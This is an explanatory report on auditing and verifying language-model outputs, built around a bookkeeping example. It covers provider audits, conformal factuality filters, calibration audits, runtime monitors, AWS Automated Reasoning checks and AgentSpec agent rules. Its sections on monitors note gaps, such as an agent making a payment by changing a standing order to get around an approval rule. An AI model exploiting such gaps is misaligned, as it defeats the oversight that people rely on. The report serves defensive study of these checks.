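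The auditor has to allow for false alarms. Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider if more than three are flagged. At their estimated false-alarm rate, an honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in 10 million. A dishonest provider with a 0.1% chance of being flagged on each request would fail on about 35% of days, so its chance of passing every day for a month would be roughly two in a million.

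The weak point in this calculation is the false-alarm rate. Guo and colleagues tested only thousands of honest answers and saw no false alarms, so they estimated the rate of one in 100,000 by fitting a statistical model to the extreme values. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an honest provider would fail as often as the dishonest one. Each proof also takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 proofs would take about as much running time as 1.2 million to 2.7 million ordinary answers. A company that serves billions of requests a day could handle this more easily than a small one. Keeping the records during everyday operation reduced throughput by at most 1%.

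The 10% minimum is a reasonable assumption for a provider trying to save money, but an accident can fall below it. An auditor would need about 37,000 queries to catch the routing fault at its initial 0.8%, assuming a 1% detection rate. That detection rate is a guess, because Guo and colleagues tested quantization and substitution, not misrouting. Their method might do better on the compiler fault, because the proof has to show that every token follows from the recorded scores and should fail if the software discarded the top-scoring token by mistake.

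### Auditing the token count

Providers usually charge by the token, and customers cannot easily recalculate the bill. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model generated it as one. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for such overcharging.

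For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the number reported. The difference, $E_i$, averages zero if the provider is honest. The auditor then updates a running score that starts at 1:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1 + \lambda E_i)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much each answer counts. This is the same betting test that the bookkeeping client could use on its postings, but applied to a bill. If $\lambda$ is small enough that the score can never become negative, an honest provider's score again has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20.

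For one small Llama model, Artola Velasco and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.07. If the model's provider added one token to every answer and nothing else varied, the score would grow by 7% with each answer and pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would pass 20 after 16. Real answers vary more, but in the experiments the test caught the dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each of three models, although each audit covered at most 100 answers.

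These providers were all simulated, and the auditor had access to the models' token probabilities. For a closed model, the provider would have to grant that access, perhaps because a regulator required it. The auditor could then also examine old bills, if customers had saved the reported tokens, so a provider could not avoid detection by reporting honestly only once the audit began.

The test does not cover reasoning that the provider hides but still charges for, since the auditor has no text to count. Guo and colleagues argue that their proofs would expose padding in this hidden reasoning, because padding adds steps that the committed model never took. They support this with a mathematical argument but did not test it separately.

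### When the settings themselves are at fault

In April 2026, after a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic traced the problems to three changes to the software and settings around the models, and reported that the API and the servers that run the models were unaffected this time.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

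On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests before Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. It had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on April 20.

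Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's executives at first attributed the complaints to changes the company had already announced in its public list of updates. Some of the most detailed outside evidence came from a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) noted that these symptoms closely matched the causes identified in Anthropic's postmortem, though the postmortem did not confirm every claim in the analysis.

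Laurenzo's approach would suit the bookkeeping service, which can see its own logs but not its vendor's servers. The service could track how many supplier lookups the model makes per invoice and how many postings go to a clerk. A sudden change in either would be a good reason to check a fresh sample, though it would not prove that the model had become less accurate.

An audit of the model servers alone would probably have found nothing wrong in March and April 2026, since they processed the requests they received. A claim of faithful execution covers the changes made in that period only if it includes the prompt, the effort setting and the program that decides what the model sees. Checking that broader claim would still expose only the bug that kept deleting old reasoning, because Anthropic had approved the lower effort setting and the word limits, and the software applied both as intended.

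Similarly, if the specified model posts the European supplier's invoice amount of "1.250", meaning 1,250, as $1.25, a valid proof would confirm only that this model made the error under the approved settings.

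## Removing doubtful claims from an answer: conformal factuality

A clerk who compares the posting with the invoice will catch the "1.250" error, because both contain an amount. Much of what language models write has no field that can be compared this way. Suppose the bookkeeping service's model also writes each client a monthly commentary on their spending. The specification has to define whether a commentary with nine true claims out of ten counts as correct.

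Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, count an answer as correct only if every claim in it is true. Few long answers meet that standard, so their method removes the most doubtful claims so that a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, meet it. It sets the cutoff by conformal prediction, which uses labelled past cases to find a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. Unlike sampling a batch, which only estimates its error rate, this method changes the outputs.

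### How the filter works

A language model first splits each answer into short claims that a person could check separately. Each claim then needs a score, which should be higher the more likely the claim is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and judge whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or left it out. A claim that all five support gets the top score. This approach fails when the model makes the same mistake in every answer, because the mistake then gets a high score.

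People then label the claims in a set of past answers as true or false. One labelled commentary might look like this:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in May was $84,200 | 0.96 | True |
| That was 12% more than in April | 0.91 | True |
| Freight costs rose the most | 0.72 | False |
| The client took on two new suppliers | 0.64 | True |
| The office rent went up | 0.35 | False |

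An answer's safe threshold is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, because keeping only the claims that score above it removes every false one. Here the threshold is 0.72. Filtering at that level also removes the true claim about new suppliers.

The service repeats this for 200 commentaries and sorts the 200 safe thresholds from lowest to highest. For an error level of 10%, it uses the 181st as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.88, the filter deletes every claim that scores 0.88 or less from each new commentary, and a model merges the remaining claims into prose. The same cutoff would have left a false claim in 19 of the 200 labelled commentaries.

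Conformal prediction normally produces a set of possible answers, such as three diagnoses that include the right one 90% of the time. Nobody could list such a set for free text, but Mohri and Hashimoto observed that a vague statement can represent one. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents all the more specific statements that imply it, including the true one that he was born on a farm in Hodgenville. Deleting claims from an answer makes it vaguer and the set larger, so the method deletes claims until the set contains the truth as often as the user requires.

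### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled answers and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if the service draws all of them at random from the same stream of work. Let $n$ be the number of labelled answers, $\alpha$ the permitted error level, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the safe thresholds of the labelled answers, and $r_{n+1}$ that of the new answer. The method sets its cutoff $\hat{q}$ at the $k$-th smallest of the first $n$, where

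$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If no two safe thresholds are equal, $r_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list of all of them. It lies at or below $\hat{q}$ exactly when it takes one of the first $k$ places, so

$$P(r_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Whenever $r_{n+1} \le \hat{q}$, the filter removes every false claim from the new answer, which completes the proof. With 200 labelled answers and an error level of 10%, $201 \times 0.9 = 180.9$, so $k$ is 181 and the probability is 181/201, or 90.05%.

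Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ matters when labels are scarce. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested a similar filter for citations with a target of 90%. With 25 labelled cases, the cutoff without the correction achieved 85% and the conformal cutoff achieved 92%. The difference disappeared at about 200 cases. The formula also requires at least 9 labelled answers for an error level of 10% and at least 99 for 1%.

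The proof does not require the scores to be accurate. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, filtered biographies at a 90% target using random scores. On average, 90.3% of the filtered biographies contained no unsupported claims, but the filter kept only 0.6% of the supported claims. Better scores therefore help the filter keep more supported claims, but they do not change the guarantee.

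The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the service might have drawn. If a service labels 200 commentaries once and keeps the resulting cutoff, its true rate will lie between about 86% and 94% in 95% of cases. To be 95% confident of a true rate of at least 90%, it should move the cutoff from the 181st safe threshold to the 188th, which deletes more claims.

### The original tests

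Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on 50 questions from each of three collections: FActScore (requests for short biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (mathematics problems). They labelled GPT-4's claims by hand and checked facts with Google. The figures below are approximate, and "correct" means an answer contained no false claim.

| Collection | Correct before | Correct after | Claims removed |
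|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The guarantee was tested by splitting each collection in half 1,000 times, setting the cutoff on one half and measuring accuracy on the other. Average accuracy was very close to the target, but accuracy varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, as expected with only 25 labelled answers.

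One MATH problem was to evaluate $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. GPT-4 calculated the middle term as $i$ instead of $-i$ and gave a total of $3i$. The filter removed both errors, leaving $i + i^{-25} + i$. The remaining steps are correct, but the reader still has to evaluate $i^{-25}$ and add the terms.

### Accuracy and completeness

Removing claims makes an answer more likely to be correct but less complete. If the filter removes every claim, the empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim. A service could therefore meet any accuracy target by returning empty answers.

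Filtering often leaves an answer empty when the model makes many errors. The biographies that Rahali and colleagues filtered contained about 41 claims each, and Wikipedia supported 41% of them. At an error level of 10%, their best filter kept 3.1% of the supported claims and left 60% of the biographies empty. On a set of medical questions, where references supported 89% of the claims, the same method kept 37% of the supported claims and left 16% of the answers empty.

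The empty answers also inflate the accuracy figure. About 91% of the filtered biographies had no unsupported claim, including the 60% that had no claims at all. Of the 40% with some content, only about three in four were fully supported. A client who reads "90% of our commentaries contain no errors" will probably assume that the figure excludes empty commentaries.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures that expose this problem: the share of answers that are not empty, their accuracy, and whether an answer still contains enough correct information to resolve the question. The third matters because an answer can keep many true claims but lose the one the reader needed.

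A specification for free text therefore has to cover both accuracy and completeness. For the commentaries, it might require that at least 90% contain no false claim, that no more than 5% are empty, and that the filter keeps at least 80% of the model's true claims on average. The conformal guarantee covers only the first requirement. The other two depend on the model and the scores, and the service can check them only by testing the filter on labelled commentaries that it did not use to set the cutoff.

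Removing many claims can make an answer less useful to readers. In a blind comparison by Rahali and colleagues, three raters judged 50 pairs of filtered and unfiltered answers. The filter had removed 80% to 93% of the claims. Excluding ties, the raters found the filtered answer more useful in only 18% of cases, and they did not find it more trustworthy overall.

A system can also accept a lower probability of correctness to keep more of the answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, aim to keep at least 70% of each answer's claims and report the probability of correctness that this allows. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", filtering at a fixed level of 90% removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering at 63% kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the reported probabilities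 ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were correct. A client might prefer the fuller commentary despite its lower probability of correctness, but would have to check it before relying on it.

Better scoring methods reduce the conflict. Cherian and colleagues combined four ways of scoring claims and kept 39% of the claims at the 90% level, compared with 24% for the scoring method that Mohri and Hashimoto preferred. Rahali and colleagues found that scoring claims by agreement among three different models preserved 3.4 times as many supported biography claims as using the best single model's score.

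*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't delete claims. It draws 20 complete answers and chooses among those whose combined score passes a calibrated threshold. It sometimes declines to answer, and always does if none pass. On MATH, once the accuracy target reached about 60%, the older filter left a large share of solutions unfinished, and the new system left fewer. On biographies, a judge model that also graded the refusals preferred the filtered answers. A biography is still of some use with claims removed, which is often not true of a proof.

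### Groups that the average hides

The guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 90% of the service's clients are shops and 10% are building firms. If 95% of the shops' commentaries are free of errors but only 45% of the building firms' are, the average is 90%. The guarantee holds even though more than half of the building firms' commentaries contain errors.

Cherian and colleagues found this pattern in biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. A filter with a single cutoff was less reliable for people whose pages get few visits, probably because the model's training data contained less about them. One remedy is a separate cutoff for each group, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) offers a version of this for answers scored by several models. But separate cutoffs require enough labelled answers in every group, which is expensive for a service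 with many kinds of client.

Cherian and colleagues instead calculate the cutoff from features of the question, such as its topic or the popularity of its subject. Their method guarantees the target level within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In their tests, it kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, and accuracy was about the same for both. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, and without further assumptions, a useful guarantee for every individual question is mathematically impossible.

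Groups that nobody listed are harder to deal with, and a model's confidence scores may not reveal them. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reports 80% confidence in every answer. Exactly 80% of the answers are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The scores are perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every error.

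Adjusting the scores cannot fix this. If the model had reported 90%, lowering the figure to 80% would reduce the average squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining error is there because the score lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a filter that used it would have to treat them alike.

Dey and colleagues therefore audit the errors that remain after the adjustment. For each answer, they subtract the stated confidence from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and test whether the differences vary with features of the question or answer, such as a mention of time. Answers to the same question often share a mistake, so the test treats each question as a single observation. In simulations where the errors of two groups canceled out at every confidence level, this test detected the errors, but a test that used only the confidence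 scores did not.

The audit can find only patterns in the features the auditor chose, so passing it does not prove that the remaining errors are small. The bookkeeping service could include the client's industry, the currency and the number of suppliers, and still miss an error that occurs only in leap years.

Small changes in confidence scores can also have large effects on decisions. In one test, Dey and colleagues assumed that a system accepts answers with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to a reviewer. Adapting one model's scores to harder problems lowered its highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers the system accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. An auditor should therefore examine both how well the scores are calibrated and how many outputs go to review.

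### Changes after calibration

The proof no longer applies if new answers come from a different source than the labelled ones. New clients, a new kind of question, or a change in how the vendor runs the model can cause this.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured the effect of such a change while keeping the questions and the trained model the same. It tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks in 12 configurations, combining three number formats with four temperatures. In these tasks, conformal prediction returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

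On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same configuration. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the configuration in use fixed but calibrated on the other 11, that rate fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Other tasks were less sensitive. On one, the average stayed within a few points of the target, although most models still fell short of it in their worst case.

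In the smudged-digit example, the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 11% at a temperature of 1 and less than 2% at 0.5. If the service calibrates at a temperature of 1 and keeps every digit with a probability of at least 5%, the set includes 3. If someone then lowers the temperature to 0.5, the same rule excludes 3, even on invoices where it is correct.

A conformal filter thus depends on faithful execution. If a vendor quantizes its model, the cutoff may stop working without any visible sign. As a remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser tested calibrating separately in each configuration and using the most cautious cutoff. This restored the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger, and it protects only against configurations that the service has tried.

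Shifts in the claims themselves have a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues set cutoffs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to a smaller model's answers, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy to the target but left many more answers empty.

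*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* traces one failure of this kind to false examples in the calibration set that were too easy to spot. Each paired a statement with a passage that obviously did not support it, but the mismatches in real use were subtler. Recalibrating on the real mismatches restored the guarantee, but the system then flagged more citations for human review. For the bookkeeping service, commentaries with planted errors would be a poor substitute for the model's own mistakes in calibration.

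The service should recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the settings. Its monthly checks should cover a sample of filtered commentaries as well as postings.

### Who decides what is true

The filter is calibrated to remove claims that a labeller would call false. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors. Other labellers might reasonably do the opposite, which would change what the 90% means. The specification therefore has to include a rule for labelling forecasts, such as "the rise in freight costs is temporary" in a commentary.

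Many later experiments use models as labellers because human labellers are expensive. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare medical claims with reference answers, many of which another language model had written. Rahali and colleagues compared a judge model's labels with human labels on 200 biography claims. The labels agreed on 85% of the claims, but the judge accepted 9 of the 28 that people found unsupported. If the labels miss a third of the false claims, the true share of error-free answers may be well below the target.

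Random labelling mistakes harm accuracy less. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested a related filter on descriptions of photographs and flipped up to 15% of the calibration labels at random. The filter became stricter and its abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%, but the error rate stayed within its limit. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that judge which of two answers is better. At 20% random errors, many of the judges gave almost no verdicts.

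Random labelling errors push the cutoff up because they mark some high-scoring true claims as false. A judge that regularly accepts plausible falsehoods pushes it down, so the service should check such a judge against human labels, as it would check a grader of postings. A program can check some claims without a labeller, for example by comparing a stated monthly total with the ledger.

### When removing a claim changes the meaning

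A true claim can become meaningless if the filter removes the claim it depends on. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational supposes that it equals a fraction $p/q$. The proof derives $p^2 = 2q^2$ and then concludes that $p^2$ is even. If the filter deletes the equation, the conclusion has no support.

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) have a model draw a graph of which claims depend on which. Their filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps every claim it depends on, and they set the cutoff by the same conformal method. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the idea to scientific writing. In both papers, language models draw the graphs, and if they miss a link, the filter can keep an unsupported step.

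When a model merges the remaining claims into prose, the original guarantee extends to the finished text only if the model adds nothing and drops nothing. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that merging can bring invented claims back. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing readers the list of claims next to the prose so that they can compare the two.

Whether a claim is true can also depend on its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) explains that a fact-checker may reach the opposite verdict once the surrounding text is restored. Suppose the June commentary reports that spending fell by 12% and that the landlord has not yet billed the rent. If the second claim is removed because it has a low score, the client reads only that spending fell. A dependency graph would probably not link the two claims, since neither follows from the other.

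The service could prevent this by having labellers judge whole commentaries instead of single claims. For each commentary, they would read every shortened version that the filter could produce and reject any that would mislead the client. The commentary's safe threshold is then the lowest cutoff at which the resulting version and all shorter ones are acceptable. The proof still holds, and labellers who read the merged prose would also catch anything the merging model had added. The drawback is that labellers have more to read, because a commentary with ten claims can have ten versions before the filter has removed everything.

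## Checking each output as it is produced: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A conformal filter limits how often commentaries contain a false claim, but the client cannot tell whether this month's commentary contains one. If the specification consists of exact rules, a program can check every output against them before anyone uses it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells such a check for language models' answers, called Automated Reasoning checks. The general method, runtime verification, is older than language models, and its theory shows which rules a program can check this way.

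### What a monitor can decide

Runtime verification checks a single run of a system against a formal rule, usually while the system is running. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) calls the checking program a monitor. The monitor reads a finite trace, the record of what the system has done so far, and gives a verdict of true if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the rule, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise.

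If the bookkeeping service must never pay the same invoice twice, the monitor's verdict is inconclusive until a second payment for any invoice appears, and false from then on. The verdict cannot be true while the service is running, because the next payment might be a duplicate.

A rule that the service must answer every client's question within five seconds works the same way, provided the trace records times. The verdict becomes false once five seconds have passed without an answer. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Monitoring of real-time properties* shows how to build three-valued monitors for rules with time limits.

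If the rule requires only that the service answer every question eventually, the monitor's verdict will always be inconclusive. No finite trace can break the rule, because a late answer could still arrive, and none can confirm it, because the next question might never be answered. Leucker and Schallhart suggest splitting the inconclusive verdict into "presumably false" when a question is waiting and "presumably true" when none is. For a contract, it is simpler to set a deadline.

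A verifier needs a model of the whole system to prove that a rule holds in every possible run, whereas a monitor needs only the events of the run it is checking. A monitor can therefore check a hosted language model that its customers cannot inspect.

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that stop a system just before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run can break only at a definite point. The ban on double payment is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the second payment. The five-second limit is also a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the contract limited the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce the limit by halting the program before it took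 too many.

Other rules concern many runs at once, so no monitor can check them from a single run. Schneider gives the example of secrecy. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. A single run also can't show whether the model would read an invoice the same way every time, or what its average error rate is.

### From a policy document to a verdict

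Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's set of filters for a language model's inputs and outputs. The customer supplies a document, such as an expense policy, and the software turns it into logical rules. When a model answers a question, the software translates the answer into the same logic. It then checks the answer against the rules using a solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together.

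Suppose a client's policy reads: "Invoices over $5,000 need a director's approval, except for rent." As a rule, this becomes

$$\text{approval} \leftrightarrow (\text{amount} > 5000 \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{rent})$$

For example, a model might tell an employee that a $6,200 invoice from the landlord needs no director's approval. The solver looks for a case that fits the policy and the stated facts but in which the invoice needs approval. If there is none, the answer follows from the policy. The solver also looks for a case that fits the policy and the facts and in which the invoice needs no approval. If there is none, the answer contradicts the policy. If both kinds of case exist, the facts do not settle the question.

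The verdict here depends on how the software translates "from the landlord". If it leaves the purpose of the invoice open, the solver cannot decide whether the answer is right. If it treats the invoice as rent, the solver produces a valid proof that the answer is right, but the answer is still wrong if the invoice was actually for repairs.

AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that automated reasoning tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". This fairly describes the solver, which gives the same verdict on the same formulas every time, but not the translation of ordinary language into formulas, which takes interpretation.

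The rules can also be wrong. If the software drops the exception for rent when it reads the policy, the solver will reject correct answers about rent. AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well a policy is defined. Customers can test their rules on sample questions and answers, which the product has been able to generate since November 2025. But if nobody compares those answers with what the company wants, the tests may repeat the mistake in the rules.

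Some policies are too vague to translate exactly. In *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows* (2025), a post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, AWS states that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions that need human judgment. A policy that requires approval for "unusually large" invoices would need a specific amount before a solver could use it.

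The check also compares the answer with the policy, not with the invoice. If the model misreads the European supplier's "1.250" as $1.25, the solver will correctly find that the policy requires no approval for $1.25.

Software can accept a translation into logic that has the wrong meaning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a system whose translations of graduate-level mathematical statements were formally acceptable 89.5% of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. These figures don't estimate AWS's error rate, because expense policies are much simpler than graduate mathematics.

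One of their examples uses the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). A model translated the claim into logic but restricted $x$ to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The same thing can happen with an expense policy. Suppose one clause requires approval for every invoice over $5,000, another says that rent never needs approval, and the software records both without making rent an exception to the first. The rules then imply that a $6,200 rent invoice both needs approval and doesn't need it. A checker can guard against this by first confirming that at least one case satisfies all the rules and facts.

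### What "up to 99%" could mean

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. It claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and "up to" makes it a best result, not an average. The claim also leaves the measure unclear. It could mean any of the following:

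- **The checker approves 99% of correct answers.** A checker that approved everything would score 100%, so this reading gives no information about the errors it misses.
- **99% of all its verdicts are right.** If 99% of the answers in the test were correct, approving everything would again be enough.
- **99% of the answers it approves are correct.** This is what a client wants to know, but the figure depends on how many wrong answers were in the test.

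A logical proof is either valid or invalid, so the 99% figure presumably describes the whole process, including the translation. AWS News Blog's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) lists adjustable confidence thresholds as a product feature, which also suggests that some steps are uncertain. A customer can measure the relevant rates by having people label a sample of its own answers, as it would to calibrate a grader.

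### Rules about form and rules about actions

Schema-constrained decoding prevents badly formed outputs instead of rejecting them afterwards. A schema is a formal description of the output's fields, such as an amount with two decimals, a date and one account code from a list. Before drawing each token, the software gives a probability of zero to every token that could not lead to text that fits the schema. The finished output therefore fits the schema unless a length limit cuts it off.

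A schema replaces some edit checks, such as the one for permitted account codes, but it guarantees only the form of the output. It allows both 1.25 and 1250.00, for example, because each is an amount with two decimals. It can also hide the fact that a scan is illegible, because the model has to write a number if the schema requires one. The service should therefore include a value that means "unreadable".

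Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a payment system, also need rules about their actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule runs before an action takes place and specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. Other rules stop the agent, take a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

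Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests. It tried to run a program for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Another 58 did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, which is probably the basis for the paper's headline figure of over 90%. On inspection, the researchers judged some flagged programs harmless, including all 24 in one category.

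They also tested a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, negligible next to the agents' running times of 10 to 25 seconds.

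The researchers had written these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results are weak evidence about hazards that nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a small share of the cases and tested them on the rest. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. In eight driving scenarios, o1's rules prevented five violations, while the researchers' own rules prevented all eight. One of o1's household rules banned pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Schneider had pointed out that a rule stricter than necessary still enforces the original one but may forbid acceptable actions, and that the strictest rule permits nothing.

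He also warned that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one. The bookkeeping service could require approval whenever its agent calls the payment function, but the agent might still be able to pay a supplier without approval by changing a standing order.

### How many errors pass the check

Suppose the service releases an output only if a checker approves it. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong outputs that the checker misses, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The share of released outputs that are wrong is

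$$\frac{em}{em + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs and a checker that misses 10% of errors and rejects 2% of correct outputs.

| | 5% wrong before the check | 60% wrong before the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 6,000 |
| Wrong outputs released | 50 | 600 |
| Correct outputs released | 9,310 | 3,920 |
| Share of released outputs that are wrong | 0.5% | 13% |

The same checker leaves 0.5% of outputs wrong in one case and 13% in the other. It divides the ratio of wrong to correct outputs by about 10, so the result depends on the original ratio. The released outputs will meet the client's 1% limit only if no more than about 9% of the model's outputs are wrong before the check.

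An average error rate can hide such a group of hard cases. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 invoices are poor scans, and the model misreads 300 of them and 200 of the other 9,500. The overall error rate is 5%, and 0.5% of the released postings are wrong. Of the 9,360 released postings, 226 come from poor scans, and 30 of those are wrong, compared with 20 of the other 9,134. The checker may also miss more errors on poor scans. If it missed 30% of those errors instead of 10%, about 31% of the released postings from poor scans would be wrong.

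AWS's 99% figure would depend just as much on how often the model is wrong if it meant that 99% of approved answers are correct. Suppose AWS measured that figure on a set of answers of which 5% were wrong, and the checker rejected 2% of the correct ones. The checker would have missed about 19% of the errors. If the same checker were used on questions that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, only about 78% of the approved answers would be correct.

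### Retries

A service can ask the model to try again when the checker rejects an output. If every invoice were equally hard and every attempt independent, retrying would let more postings through without changing the share of them that are wrong. In practice, poor scans make up a larger share of the rejected invoices than of the whole batch.

In the example with 500 poor scans, the checker rejects 640 postings on the first attempt. The table shows what happens if each new attempt has the same chance of an error as the first.

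| | Postings released | Wrong postings released | Left for clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 9,360 | 50 | 640 |
| One retry | 9,836 | 67 | 164 |
| Retry until approved | 10,000 | 87 | 0 |

About 3.6% of the postings released after the first retry are wrong, nearly seven times the rate without retries. The batch as a whole still meets the 1% limit, but the postings that needed a retry are its least reliable.

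The effect is strongest when the model cannot give a correct answer, such as when the amount is missing from the scan. If the model generates a different wrong amount each time and the checker misses 10% of wrong amounts, there is a 41% chance that one will pass within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten. The service should therefore limit the number of attempts and send invoices that reach the limit to a clerk. With a deterministic model, each retry must also change the prompt, the seed or the scan.

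*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compared two kinds of retry on 72 programming tasks. A redraw asks the model for a fresh answer to the original prompt, while a repair shows it the rejected answer and the error report. Both started from the same first answer, and one retry was allowed if that answer failed a limited set of public tests. The result was then graded on fuller tests that were hidden from the models and the retry procedure.

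| | Ornith 1.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 51% | 56% |
| Correct with a redraw | 60% | 63% |
| Correct with a repair | 53% | 64% |
| Best possible result with a perfect retry | 76% | 88% |

None of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study does not show whether a redraw or a repair is better. The two models are also small, and each was run only once per task.

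The limit in the last row is more informative. Of the wrong first answers, 17 of Ornith's 35 and 9 of Gemma's 32 passed the public tests, so those tasks were never retried and better retries could not have corrected them. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the tests checked little more than whether the code would load. Retries succeeded less often than first attempts, as expected if the retried tasks were harder. Redraws worked on 6 of 18 tasks for Ornith and 5 of 23 for Gemma.

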